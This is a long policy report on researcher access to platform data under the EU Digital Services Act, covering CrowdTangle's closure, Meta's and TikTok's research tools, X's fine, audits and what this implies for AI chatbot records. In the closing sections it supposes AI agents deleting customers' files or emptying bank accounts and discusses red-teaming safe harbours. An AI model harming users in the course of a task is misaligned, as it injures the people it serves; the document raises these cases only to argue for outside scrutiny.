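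Meta's clean room also deletes researchers' local files and results on the first of every month. In *Coming to Terms with the Meta Content Library and Its Limitations*, Bruns (2026) reports a talk by Laura Vodden, a colleague, on how this complicates long projects and causes teams to hit data retrieval limits. Testers at a Canadian university lab encountered a similar rule in 2023. Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta’s New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024) warns that a repeated analysis may give different results because users have deleted posts in the meantime. SOMAR's rules exempt approved projects on systemic risks in the EU from the deletion. The exemption's wording closely follows the DSA, so researchers whose work fits the law's categories get better terms than everyone else.

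### Embarrassment or privacy?

Many of CrowdTangle's users believe that Meta closed it because its findings hurt the company. The timing supports this view, since the company broke up the team after months of bad publicity from Roose's lists. Silverman testified that it was uncomfortable inside Facebook when campaigners, or the White House, used the team's data to attack the company. YouTube and TikTok published almost nothing and avoided most of that criticism, so people at Facebook often discussed whether doing nothing would be wiser.

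Meta's defenders can point to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's quiz app. Clegg told Axios that there was "quite a lot of retrenchment" after the scandal broke in 2018. Silverman concedes that openness takes money and staff and carries legal and privacy risks. CrowdTangle's copies of deleted posts were also a problem. Albright's use of them served the public, but they could also have exposed posts that ordinary people had deleted for good reasons.

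Privacy explains some of the library's design. People with 100 followers may not expect strangers to study their posts in bulk, so it is sensible to keep those posts in a clean room. But privacy is a poor explanation for closing CrowdTangle, which covered public pages, public groups and verified profiles, whereas Cambridge Analytica had taken data that users had not made public. Privacy also doesn't explain why newsrooms can't use the library for politicians' posts. Meta lets approved academics download posts by large accounts to their own computers, so it evidently doesn't consider those posts very sensitive.

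Fear of embarrassment seems to better explain why Meta broke up the CrowdTangle team and excluded newsrooms from the Meta Content Library. But the library gives researchers view counts that Facebook once kept to itself, so Meta does not seem determined to hide everything. It seems willing to tolerate scrutiny by academics, who take months to publish, but not by reporters, who could publish embarrassing findings every day.

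### What stopped when the tool closed

Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes* (2024) reported that CrowdTangle's historical data went offline along with the tool. Other projects depended on its feed, including a system run by Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino that detected groups of accounts sharing the same links and sent the results to fact-checkers three times a day. CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, did not permit that kind of automatic export.

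*Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) describes a May 2024 survey of 36 users. Thirty-two expected the closure to hinder their work, and one academic institution said it would probably stop studying Facebook. Eleven had applied for access to the library, and four had received it. The sample is small, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to respond, but the complaint about access matches other evidence. Tens of thousands of people had used CrowdTangle, while Engadget reported that the library had several hundred users around the time of the closure.

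Meta directed newsrooms to commercial products such as NewsWhip. Pablo Fernández, who runs the Argentinian fact-checking organisation Chequeado, had already told Poynter in 2022 that small Latin American outlets could not afford such subscriptions. Chequeado now uses Arbiter, an independent AI-based monitoring tool that began accepting newsrooms in early 2026, according to GIJN's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle* (2026). More than 100 organisations have users registered with Arbiter, which gets its posts from platform APIs, academic collections and companies that copy data from websites. It can operate without Meta's goodwill, but platforms can still cut off some of its data, as X did to many academics when it ended free API access in 2023.

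Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, concludes that researchers need several routes to data at once. The article summarises a British taskforce's recommendations: legal protection for copying public data, better ways for users to donate their own data, and an independent body through which researchers could obtain the remaining data. The independent body would take years to build, but the other two measures would at least give researchers some data if a company closed its own tool.

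AI companies' usage reports are voluntary in the same way. In February 2025, Anthropic launched its Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people use its chatbot Claude for, with tables of aggregated data that anyone can download. If Anthropic ended the series, copies of those tables would survive, whereas most CrowdTangle users were left with no such copies. But Anthropic chooses the sample of conversations, defines the categories and decides when to publish. Outsiders cannot search the conversations to compile a list that the company would rather not see, as Roose did with Facebook posts. An economist using the series to track how AI is changing office work would get no new data from it if Anthropic ended it. Publishing also exposes Anthropic to questions about awkward figures, which a competitor can avoid by publishing nothing.

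## How do researchers get platform data in the EU, and who has been let in?

Meta had offered CrowdTangle voluntarily, so its users could only protest when Meta closed it. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal claim to data from the largest services. They apply to the company for access to public data, and to a national regulator for vetted access to internal data. The regulator can order the company to provide the internal data.

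The public-data duty has applied since 2023. Some researchers have obtained data under it, and it has led to a fine and a court order. The vetted route opened at the end of October 2025, and by 20 May 2026 nobody had obtained any data through it.

### Public data, where the company decides

Applicants for public data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, be able to keep the data secure, and ask for no more than the project needs. Their research must also contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU. They don't need a university post, but reporters at commercial newsrooms are less certain to qualify than researchers at non-profit bodies, because a platform could argue that the reporters aren't independent of commercial interests.

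The platform judges whether an applicant meets these conditions. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator and the Digital Services Coordinator for most of the big platforms, cannot make a public-data request on a researcher's behalf, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Each platform writes its own application form. In *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) report that Snap's form had 8 questions and Meta's had 55, including one about the applicant's date of birth. Some applicants described long exchanges in which a platform kept asking them to narrow the project.

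The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible", so researchers and platforms can also disagree about what the right covers. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar, argues for a broad reading in Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025). Her hard cases include posts that anyone can read after opening a free account, "private" Facebook groups with millions of members, and videos that a parent posted publicly but expected only relatives to watch. She would generally count such material as accessible and protect people by setting conditions on each project. For example, a team studying healthcare fraud could collect posts from a cancer patients' group but discard anything that identifies the patients.

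Keller would apply the same approach to posts that a platform has removed. Unlike the rules for ad repositories, Article 40 doesn't exclude removed content, and Keller thinks this was deliberate.

The alternative is a fixed cut-off, such as a minimum number of followers. This would be easier to apply, but if the platform sets the number, it also decides how much outsiders can study. Meta has changed its definition three times since it launched its research API, according to Bekavac and Palmieri's *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (2026). Keller's approach partly shares this problem, because on this route the platform is also the first to judge whether a project's conditions are adequate.

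### Vetted access, step by step

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for getting internal data. It is a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the DSA left the Commission to write. A team at a Dutch university might, for example, want to know what TikTok recommended to teenagers who had searched for dieting advice.

The team would start with TikTok's data catalogue. Every very large service must publish one, describing the data that researchers can request and suggesting how to give access to it. The company must update the catalogue regularly, particularly with data on the risks it has identified in its own assessments. The catalogue needn't be exhaustive, and researchers may ask for data that it omits. The regulation's examples of what they can request include:

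- what individual users saw and how they reacted;
- the results of tests that a company ran on a new feature before launch;
- advertising prices;
- logs of changes to content moderation systems.

In practice, researchers will struggle to request datasets they don't know exist. Seiling and colleagues suggest checking the catalogues against companies' other documentation and their employees' presentations.

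The team then applies through the Commission's online portal. Each member must prove affiliation with a research organisation, declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The application must disclose the funding, describe the data, and justify the amount and the period of access. It must also identify the risks to privacy, security and confidentiality, and describe how the team will address them. Seiling and colleagues expect this last requirement to be the most demanding and warn that many institutions lack the technical capacity to meet it.

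The final regulation requires only a short summary of the topic, the company and the data in the application. An earlier draft would have required an abstract of the project, and critics worried that a platform that knew what a team was looking for could tamper with the data. Researchers can give the regulator more detail, which it should keep from the platform.

The Dutch team can apply to the coordinator in the Netherlands or directly to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which accepts applications only in English or Irish. Because it expects many applications, the Irish regulator encourages applicants in the EU to apply through their own country's coordinator. But that coordinator gives only a preliminary assessment. The Irish regulator makes the decision and must tell the team why if it refuses.

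If the regulator approves, it sends TikTok a "reasoned request" that sets the start date, end date and form of access. TikTok might transfer the data to the university, or the team might have to work in a secure environment run by TikTok or a third party. The operator of such an environment must give each researcher an individual login, log all access, and provide enough computing power for the project. The regulator publishes a summary of each request on the portal, where other researchers can see what they might ask for.

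TikTok must supply documentation, such as codebooks that explain the data fields. It may not restrict the team's analysis software or make the team delete data unless the request says so. Under these rules, Meta would need the regulator's agreement to apply its clean room's monthly file deletion to a vetted project.

TikTok can ask the regulator to amend the request on the grounds that it doesn't have access to the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. When judging a security objection, the regulator considers how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the safeguards in the request already deal with it.

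If TikTok disagrees with the answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and if the mediation fails, the regulator's last decision stands. The researchers can join only by invitation.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, extendable |
| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days |
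| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Coordinator and platform | 40 working days |

Seiling and colleagues add this up to 175 working days, or close to nine months, and call it a dependable timeframe for planning research. That seems optimistic, because the coordinator can extend its 80 days and either side can go to court before, during or after mediation. The law firm Matheson advises in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a platform which thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may need to appeal as soon as it receives the request.

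### The first seven months of vetted access

The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A day later, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Matheson's 2026 note adds that the Irish regulator had not yet issued any reasoned requests, so platforms under its authority had not yet had any to object to.

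Some of this delay is procedural, since an application filed in February could still have been within its 80 working days on 19 May. Applications filed before late January should normally have been answered by then. But the Commission gave no breakdown of filing dates or refusals, so the 49 can't be used to calculate a rejection rate.

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a first-hand account of one refusal. A team applied for TikTok data through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal became available. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026, at about the 80-day limit, that the application had failed five of the seven conditions. It said that, among other things, the team had not shown that it was independent enough from commercial interests or that it could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.

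Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the system, hosted by the European Research Council, that discussed the procedure in detail. The team still could not satisfy the regulator, so newcomers will probably struggle too. The regulator did at least tell the team which conditions it had failed, whereas many people who applied to X for public data never got a usable explanation.

### How X turned researchers away

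The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failures in researchers' access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses this part of the decision in detail. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had tried and failed to get data from X, but the Commission also relied on X's internal documents and exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts.

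It identified four problems:

1. X interpreted the eligibility conditions too narrowly.
2. Its process for reviewing applications fell below the law's basic standards.
3. It gave successful applicants too little data. (The Commission also examined the length of access, but did not find a breach on that point.)
4. Its terms of service prohibited researchers from collecting public data themselves.

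For the first five months of the duty, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of them. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) presents this one-month figure as X's general rate. X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time.

X's handling of applications is stronger evidence of obstruction than its low acceptance rate, since many of the applications may have been poor. X would ask an applicant for more information on one point, then reject the application on another. It sometimes left applicants without a reply for more than a month but gave them two weeks to answer its questions.

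X rejected researchers outside the EU on data protection grounds. The Commission answered that the research must concern risks in the EU, but the researcher can live anywhere. X must make sure that any transfer of personal data abroad complies with EU privacy law. The Commission also ruled that a platform may not reject someone solely for lacking an affiliation, because only vetted access requires one.

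The Commission decided that charging researchers for access unlawfully restricts research, particularly when the platform offers them no alternative. The data was equivalent to what X sold to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month for its "Pro" plan. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that this also undermines X's argument that the data was confidential.

The ruling may not reach the University of Michigan's fees for its clean room with Meta's data, since Meta's own is free.

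X's most ambitious argument was that research projects must be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU, and about how X's systems work rather than how people use them. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American researcher who collects posts about elections in several countries, some of them in the EU, to study influence operations. The project would not qualify on X's reading, because it includes other countries and studies what bad actors post.

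The Commission rejected this. Research on users and content qualifies, and a project may look beyond the EU if that helps to explain risks within it. The DSA requires researchers to use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding these risks. The Commission read this as limiting what researchers do with the data, without requiring every post to concern the EU. It also accepted small exploratory studies and a wide range of disciplines. It did not settle how far a publication based on the data may go into other subjects.

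### Scraping without permission

The Commission's ruling on scraping, the automatic copying of data from web pages, has the widest consequences. X's terms prohibited scraping, and the Commission found that such a ban directly contradicts Article 40(12). Researchers who meet the conditions don't need to ask first, because waiting for permission could cause the "undue delay" that the law forbids. X may still detect and block them, in which case they would have to contact X and show that they qualify.

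Scraping lets outsiders check a platform's official data against what its service displays. Bekavac and Palmieri did this for Instagram and TikTok by scraping the feeds of test accounts and then looking for the same posts in the companies' research tools.

In its July 2026 action plan, X promised researchers free access, faster screening and "appropriate volumes of data". It will also state in its terms that eligible researchers are not contractually prohibited from scraping. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan. It is also challenging the fine in the EU courts.

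Bekavac and Palmieri see several gaps in the plan. Nobody has defined "appropriate volumes", and X could stop forbidding scraping in its terms but still block scrapers by technical means. The planned outside audit, which already worried the board of national regulators, might only confirm that an application form and a fee waiver exist. They note that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of the DSA's risk audits. They propose comparing what the API returns with what users saw, a test that would be much harder to pass with paperwork alone.

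### Suing for access

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit that studies elections, sued X instead of waiting for the Commission. Alvarado Rincón works for DRI, and Ruf and Bering work for GFF, the Berlin legal group that supported DRI's lawsuit, so their account of the case comes from the winning side.

DRI lost its first case, over research on German elections, because it had waited too long to sue. It was seeking an interim order, which courts grant only in urgent cases, and German courts may doubt the urgency if an applicant waits more than a month or two. For its next project, on online debate around Hungary's 2026 election, DRI set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

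A Berlin regional court dismissed this application too, for lack of jurisdiction, because X has its EU base in Ireland and companies must normally be sued where they are established. DRI appealed, and on 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court ruled that it could hear the case. It treated the denial of data as a tort, a civil wrong for which EU rules can allow a company to be sued elsewhere. The ruling matters because litigation in Ireland is expensive, and few research budgets could cover the costs of losing there.

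X argued that only individuals could qualify as researchers and that DRI was "an activist organization with political objectives". The court rejected both arguments. X also called DRI's data protection measures insufficient but did not explain why. The court ordered X to give DRI access to public data through its API until 30 June 2026, without quota limits. It agreed that requesting data from three months before the election to three months after it was proportionate.

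The order came in time for the election, whereas the Commission had taken two years from opening its proceedings to fining X. But other courts, even in Germany, don't have to follow the Berlin ruling. According to Peers, it was still unclear from the case law in October 2026 whether individuals can enforce the DSA against very large services in court. The fast procedure also suits projects with a fixed date, such as an election. A team studying the slow effects of a recommender system on teenagers would find it harder to show that it couldn't wait for an ordinary lawsuit.

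### Meta, TikTok and AliExpress

In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. Both companies have since settled other DSA charges. TikTok's December 2025 commitments concerned its ad repository. Meta's commitments, described in *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026), cover the tools for reporting illegal posts and challenging moderation decisions, which were also part of the October findings. The charges over researchers' access therefore appear to be still open against both companies, more than a year later. AliExpress has made commitments to the Commission on public data for research.

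### What an AI record could borrow

For records of chatbot conversations or agents' actions, the best feature of vetted access is that someone other than the company decides who gets the data. X showed the risk of letting a company vet the people who want to study it, and an AI company would have at least as much reason as X to turn away a team looking for cases in which its agent had deleted customers' files.

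The duty to give reasons would also work well for AI. Refused applicants can correct a weak security plan if they know it was the problem, and a regulator can see whether a company keeps inventing new objections. Free access matters because testing an AI system may take very many queries, which companies usually charge for. But the Commission's ruling on fees concerned public data, so a law on AI records would need to settle who pays for access to internal records.

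The Commission's broad reading of the purpose test would also be useful. It could cover a study of how fraudsters use a chatbot if the study helped to explain a systemic risk in the EU, even if some of the fraudsters and victims lived elsewhere. X's reading would exclude the study because it concerns users' behaviour.

The division between public and internal data would work less well for chatbots than for social networks, where outsiders can study a great deal through public-data access. Chatbot conversations are private, so researchers would have to request nearly everything of interest through the slower, vetted route. The company may replace the system during the nine-month wait for data. Unless it had to preserve the old model and its logs from the day of the application, the researchers might have nothing left to test.

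Most journalists can't use vetted access, which would also limit them more with deployed AI than with social networks, where they can still look at what is public. A reporter with a tip that an AI agent had emptied people's bank accounts would have no comparable public material to check, and would have to wait for an academic team to apply for access, get it and publish.

The work would also fall on regulators that are already busy. For each application, the Irish coordinator has to assess the researchers' independence, their security measures, compliance with privacy law and the link to systemic risk, and then deal with the platform's objections. It must also keep monitoring researchers after access begins, because it can withdraw access from those who no longer meet the conditions. Sending applications through other countries' coordinators saves it some of the initial checking, but it still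 decides every application for data from a platform established in Ireland.

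## How can outsiders tell whether a record is complete?

Researchers who get a platform's data still have to decide whether to believe it. A record can look complete and still lack whatever the company missed, filtered out or preferred not to show. In its 2026 risk assessment, TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that it was unclear whether that was all the synthetic video on the platform. Without the total, outsiders can't tell whether TikTok labelled nearly all of it or only a small fraction.

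Outsiders can't confirm that a record is complete by asking the company for more data, because the new data has the same source. Facebook once gave academics a dataset that turned out to omit a large share of its US users. A tamper-evident log reveals that someone later deleted an entry, but not that the company left something unrecorded in the first place.

Outsiders need a list, compiled independently of the record, of items the record should contain. They look up each item in the record, and the share they find is an estimate of the record's coverage.

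### Building a baseline

Researchers can run test accounts, often called sockpuppets, and save everything the platform sends them. They choose each account's age, location and interests, and they expose no real person's data. But a platform that recognises a test account may treat it differently from a real user's.

Data donations come from real users, who install a browser extension or hand over a file of their own viewing history. They show what those users actually saw, but volunteers may differ from other users. Scraping can cover far more material than donations, but it collects only what the scraper can open, and platforms' terms often forbid it.

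The researchers then have to match each item to its entry. This is easy if the platform and the record use the same identifier. Otherwise, the researchers must search by text, author or date, and every entry they overlook counts as missing. A delay between collection and lookup also matters, because users and platforms delete posts in the meantime.

Suppose a team collects a random sample of 400 posts that users saw and finds 312 of them in the record. Coverage is 312/400, or 78%. The usual margin of error for a sample this size is 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 400), or about 4 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 74% and 82%. This margin accounts only for chance in the sampling. If the team misses one in twenty of the sampled posts that are in the record, the record actually holds about 328 of them, or 82%, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

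Now suppose that 40 of the 400 posts broke the platform's rules and that the record holds only 10 of those. Someone who has only the record sees 10 violations in 312 posts, a rate of 3.2%, but the true rate in the sample is 10%. The record covers 78% of the posts overall, but only 25% of the posts that broke the rules and 84% of the rest. Correcting for the overall coverage therefore raises the estimate only to about 13 violations (10 divided by 0.78), when there were 40.

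The team has to measure coverage separately for the posts it cares about, and there are usually few of them. With only 40 violations in the baseline, the 25% figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

### Two test accounts, two research tools

Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer of the University of St. Gallen made a comparison of this kind in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*. They ran one test account on Instagram from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election, and one on TikTok in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. Each followed political accounts. An AI model scored the posts each account received, and the account liked the highest-scoring ones, which led the platform to recommend more like them.

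The researchers used the two accounts for more than 200 hours to collect over 4,000 posts from Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed, both of which recommend only public posts. Between March and June 2025, they looked for all of these posts, political or not, in the Meta Content Library and TikTok's research API.

Matching was simple on TikTok because a video's web address contains an identifier that the API accepts. Meta's library uses its own identifiers, so the researchers first uploaded the addresses of the posting accounts to find out which ones the library included. They then searched those accounts for each post's caption, within the right dates. They manually checked 35 posts with duplicate captions and 79 with no caption.

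One study concluded that researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts it examined. Meta's minimum follower count was the main reason Instagram posts were unavailable.

| Minimum followers | In force | Posts in the test feed excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | From November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | From November 2025 | 2.47% |

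The 50% figure is therefore out of date. It is also a little puzzling, because it almost equals the share that the 25,000 cut-off alone would leave, but Meta had dropped that cut-off before the researchers began their searches. The paper doesn't separate posts the searches failed to find from posts the old rule would have excluded.

Deletion could account for nearly all of the quarter of TikTok videos missing from the API. When the researchers checked the collected videos on TikTok itself, 17.7% were gone by 17 February 2025 and 23.3% by 4 March. Whether that makes the API incomplete depends on what the record is for. Someone studying what voters saw needs the deleted videos, and between a third and two fifths of those had already passed 100,000 plays. By the last check, 46% of the political videos were gone, compared with 21% of the others. But only about a tenth of the TikTok feed was political,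 so this comparison rests on few videos, and the researchers could not tell how many TikTok had removed and how many their creators had.

Even the posts that researchers can retrieve are missing much of their data. In July 2023, one team found that TikTok's API exposed 32 of the 186 parameters that the website sends to a browser. Bekavac and Mayer later found that 100 of 236 were exposed for one Instagram post. Some of the missing fields have names such as "integrity_review_decision" and "sharing_friction_info", which suggest that they record whether Meta judged a post harmful or slowed its spread. Neither company documents the missing fields, so this is a guess. Without these fields, researchers can't see how the platform treated a post.

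Neither Meta's tool nor TikTok's includes stories or live broadcasts, and both limit the number of queries. TikTok allows 1,000 requests a day, and Meta allows 1,000 queries a week. Each test account received 200 to 300 posts in about an hour of daily browsing, so looking up one account's posts individually would use up Meta's weekly quota in three to five days.

The researchers argue that sockpuppets do no harm here, because the study measures only the difference between what a user gets and what a researcher gets. That is right about whether the gaps exist, but the percentages depend on what the two accounts received. Both accounts belonged to a fictional man in Switzerland with a strong interest in another country's election. An account that watched football or make-up videos might have received more posts from large accounts, which the follower rule would have let through. The margin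 of error from the invented example does not apply either, because thousands of posts from one feed are not independent observations. The country, period and share of political content also differed between the platforms, so the study can't show that TikTok's tool is better than Meta's.

### A quarter of a million donated videos

Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) tested the same tool in *TikTok's Research API*, using a much larger baseline of about 260,000 videos from users' donated data. At first the API returned nothing for 70,239 of them, or 27%.

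The team scraped the videos' pages and found that about 36% of the missing ones were deleted, private or visible only to friends. It also found a fault in the API, which sometimes left out public videos when a batch of 100 included one that was no longer public. Requesting the videos in new batches, and then one at a time, recovered another 18%. The remaining 46%, about one in eight of all the donated videos, were public but still unavailable through the API.

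According to TikTok's documentation, the API excludes creators in Canada, which explains some of these. Almost 10,000 were advertisements. The API also lacked TikTok's own announcements, including a video with more than 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to a proposed US ban. The team found no reason for 21% of the original 70,239, and the API doesn't provide one.

Donated viewing histories may contain unusual videos, so the team ran a second test. For a week in May 2025, it collected the first 100 videos that TikTok showed each day to a logged-out visitor in Germany. It then picked ten older posts at random from each of 339 creators. The API returned all ten for 69.3% of the creators and none for 1.5%, including The Sun, a British newspaper with 30 million followers.

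The team noticed the batch fault only because it started with videos that it knew existed. Someone who searched the API for a hashtag would have received a plausible list of videos, with no sign that any were missing. The team now keeps a public dashboard that checks every day whether the API returns ten videos it has failed to return before, which is an easy way to learn when TikTok repairs something or breaks it again.

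### The audits that platforms pay for

The auditors that the largest services must hire under Article 37 of the DSA could in principle check a public record's completeness far better than other outsiders, because they can compare it with the company's internal systems. Some have found gaps that way. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) notes that auditors found platforms had sent duplicate entries to the DSA Transparency Database and left others out, because the platforms monitored only part of the transmission.

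But each platform picks its own auditor, and the contract can narrow the work. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) quotes an agreement between the accounting firm EY and Meta under which EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. EY therefore tested Facebook against the text of the law, supplemented where possible by Meta's own definitions. For instance, Facebook counts 72 hours as "timely" when it handles a complaint. Holznagel found no place in the report where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. For YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms.

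Annabell, in *DSA Audits*, compared how auditors checked whether eight platforms met their duty to let users mark a post as paid promotion. All eight platforms passed. The only step common to all eight audits was asking the company's staff how the system worked. Most of the reports gave no sample size, and the one that did, for LinkedIn, reported a sample of one video.

Many of these checks are procedural. An auditor confirms that a company has a written process for assessing risks and lists a measure for each one, but doesn't check whether the company found the right risks. A platform could pass even if its well-documented research API returned only half of what users see.

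X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor in the first round to issue negative opinions on how a service assessed and reduced systemic risks, according to Albert in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. Among other things, X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of its data-related risks but did not produce it. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation, and then hired another firm, BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating.

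X was free to change auditors, and BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. But X could have read that guidance before hiring BDO, so it had good reason to expect a less critical report. Pornhub kept a critical auditor, FTI, but doing so evidently doesn't oblige a company to act on the auditor's findings. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI has now rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years running, and that Pornhub still refuses to introduce site-wide age verification.

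The auditors also have reasons to be cautious. If the European Commission is investigating a platform's compliance with a duty, it may hold evidence that the auditors haven't seen, and an auditor who gave a clean opinion could look negligent a year later. Albert suspects that fear of legal liability is the real motive. That fear is understandable, because the Commission's rules require opinions with a "reasonable level of assurance", which is a demanding standard when nobody has agreed what an adequate assessment of risks to public debate looks like. During the drafting, the audit firm Forvis Mazars asked for a lower level in the first year, until auditors and platforms shared an understanding of the criteria. These difficulties explain some caution about broad duties, but they don't explain why an audit would rely on a sample of one video.

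Results have since improved on paper. KPMG reviewed 23 reports published in late 2025 and found that 79% of opinions on individual duties were positive, 15% were positive with comments, and 6% were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. But the failures were spread across many services, so 19 of the 23 still received a negative overall opinion. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its counts come from public documents.

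None of the 23 services got a negative opinion on researchers' access to data, although the Commission fined X and brought preliminary charges against Meta and TikTok over that duty. Auditors declined to conclude on public-data access for about a quarter of the services, mostly because of the Commission's investigations. Every opinion BDO gave on X's individual duties was positive or positive with comments. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went in one year from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service. A reader can't tell whether Wikipedia got worse or the auditor got stricter.

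As of 1 December 2026, some reports from the latest round had not yet appeared. Scott and Jahangir observe that the documents don't address whether companies keep their users safe.

Before the DSA became law, the Counter Extremism Project (2021) proposed paying auditors from an industry-wide fund, rotating them every several years and barring them from consulting for the companies they audit. A fund would weaken auditors' incentive to please the companies they audit, if those companies no longer chose their auditors. Rotation is less clearly useful, because a rotation rule would have given X a respectable reason to drop FTI.

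### What happened to the Ad Observatory

Outsiders who build their own baseline take a legal risk that a company's hired auditor does not. The best-known case is the Ad Observatory at New York University (NYU). Volunteers installed its browser extension, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's stated reasons for showing each ad. This gave the researchers a baseline for checking Facebook's own ad library.

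In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook demanded that the team shut the extension down, but the team kept it running. On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also ended their access to the ad library's API and to CrowdTangle. Laura Edelson, who helped lead the project, had also helped measure how many political advertisements Facebook missed, using the library.

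Facebook said the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and that a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the company to act. The researchers answered that these people were advertisers. Two days after the ban, an FTC official wrote to Facebook's chief executive that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

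Facebook's privacy concern had some basis so soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but its sanction went well beyond stopping the extension. Facebook objected to the team's baseline and responded by cutting off access to the company's own record, and a team needs both to measure coverage.

The terms of today's research tools expose researchers to the same risk. Meta and TikTok restrict scraping and combining their research data with other data. Bekavac and Mayer did both, and argue that there is no other way to test whether the tools are complete. The Commission's ruling against X should now protect eligible researchers who scrape public data.

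For AI, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime usually means asking it to, which breaks the company's rules and can get the tester's account suspended. Under the proposal, the company would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing its systems in good faith and reporting flaws responsibly. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

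The second promise is harder to design. A fraudster facing an account closure can also claim to be a researcher, so someone has to tell the two apart. If the company decides who counts as a researcher, it can turn away its critics, as X did. Under the proposal, independent bodies such as universities could approve testers in advance, or suspended researchers could get a proper appeal.

A voluntary promise also lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and it binds nobody else. If a tester instructs an AI agent to break into a website, the website's owner can still sue. Law could give firmer protection, but in 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety testing from the ban on circumventing digital locks. It reasoned that testers' main problem was companies' control over accounts, which the ban does not govern.

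### Chatbots have no shared feed

Every baseline so far relied on many people being able to see the same item. A TikTok video has one address, which a volunteer, a scraper and the API can all point to. A chatbot writes each answer for one user, so nobody else can find it by browsing. If an AI company published a record of harmful answers with users' details removed, even a person who had received one of those answers might not recognise the entry.

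Researchers can test whether a record is complete by creating items that it should contain. Suppose a company claims to log every conversation in which its chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon. A team could use test accounts to obtain 50 such answers, then ask an auditor with access to the log how many of them appear in it. This measures coverage, but only for the kinds of request the team thought of, and only if the company doesn't recognise the accounts. Real offenders may phrase things differently, spread a plan over several weeks or write in a language the team doesn't speak.

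Donated conversations would be more realistic, but harmful ones are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 broke a rule, a random sample of 4,000 would most likely contain no violations. A team would need about 400,000 conversations to expect 40 violations, the number in the invented example, and even 40 gave a margin of 13 points. No volunteer project is likely to read 400,000 private conversations, and not many people should want one to. The company already holds all the conversations, so a sound baseline for rare harms would probably have to come from its own servers, with someone outside the company drawing the sample.

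## What must OpenAI open now that EU platform law covers ChatGPT?

In the EU, outsiders will soon have a legal claim to some of the data OpenAI holds. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Until then, the only search engines with that designation were Google Search, with 364 million monthly EU users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. ChatGPT had 159.1 million, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

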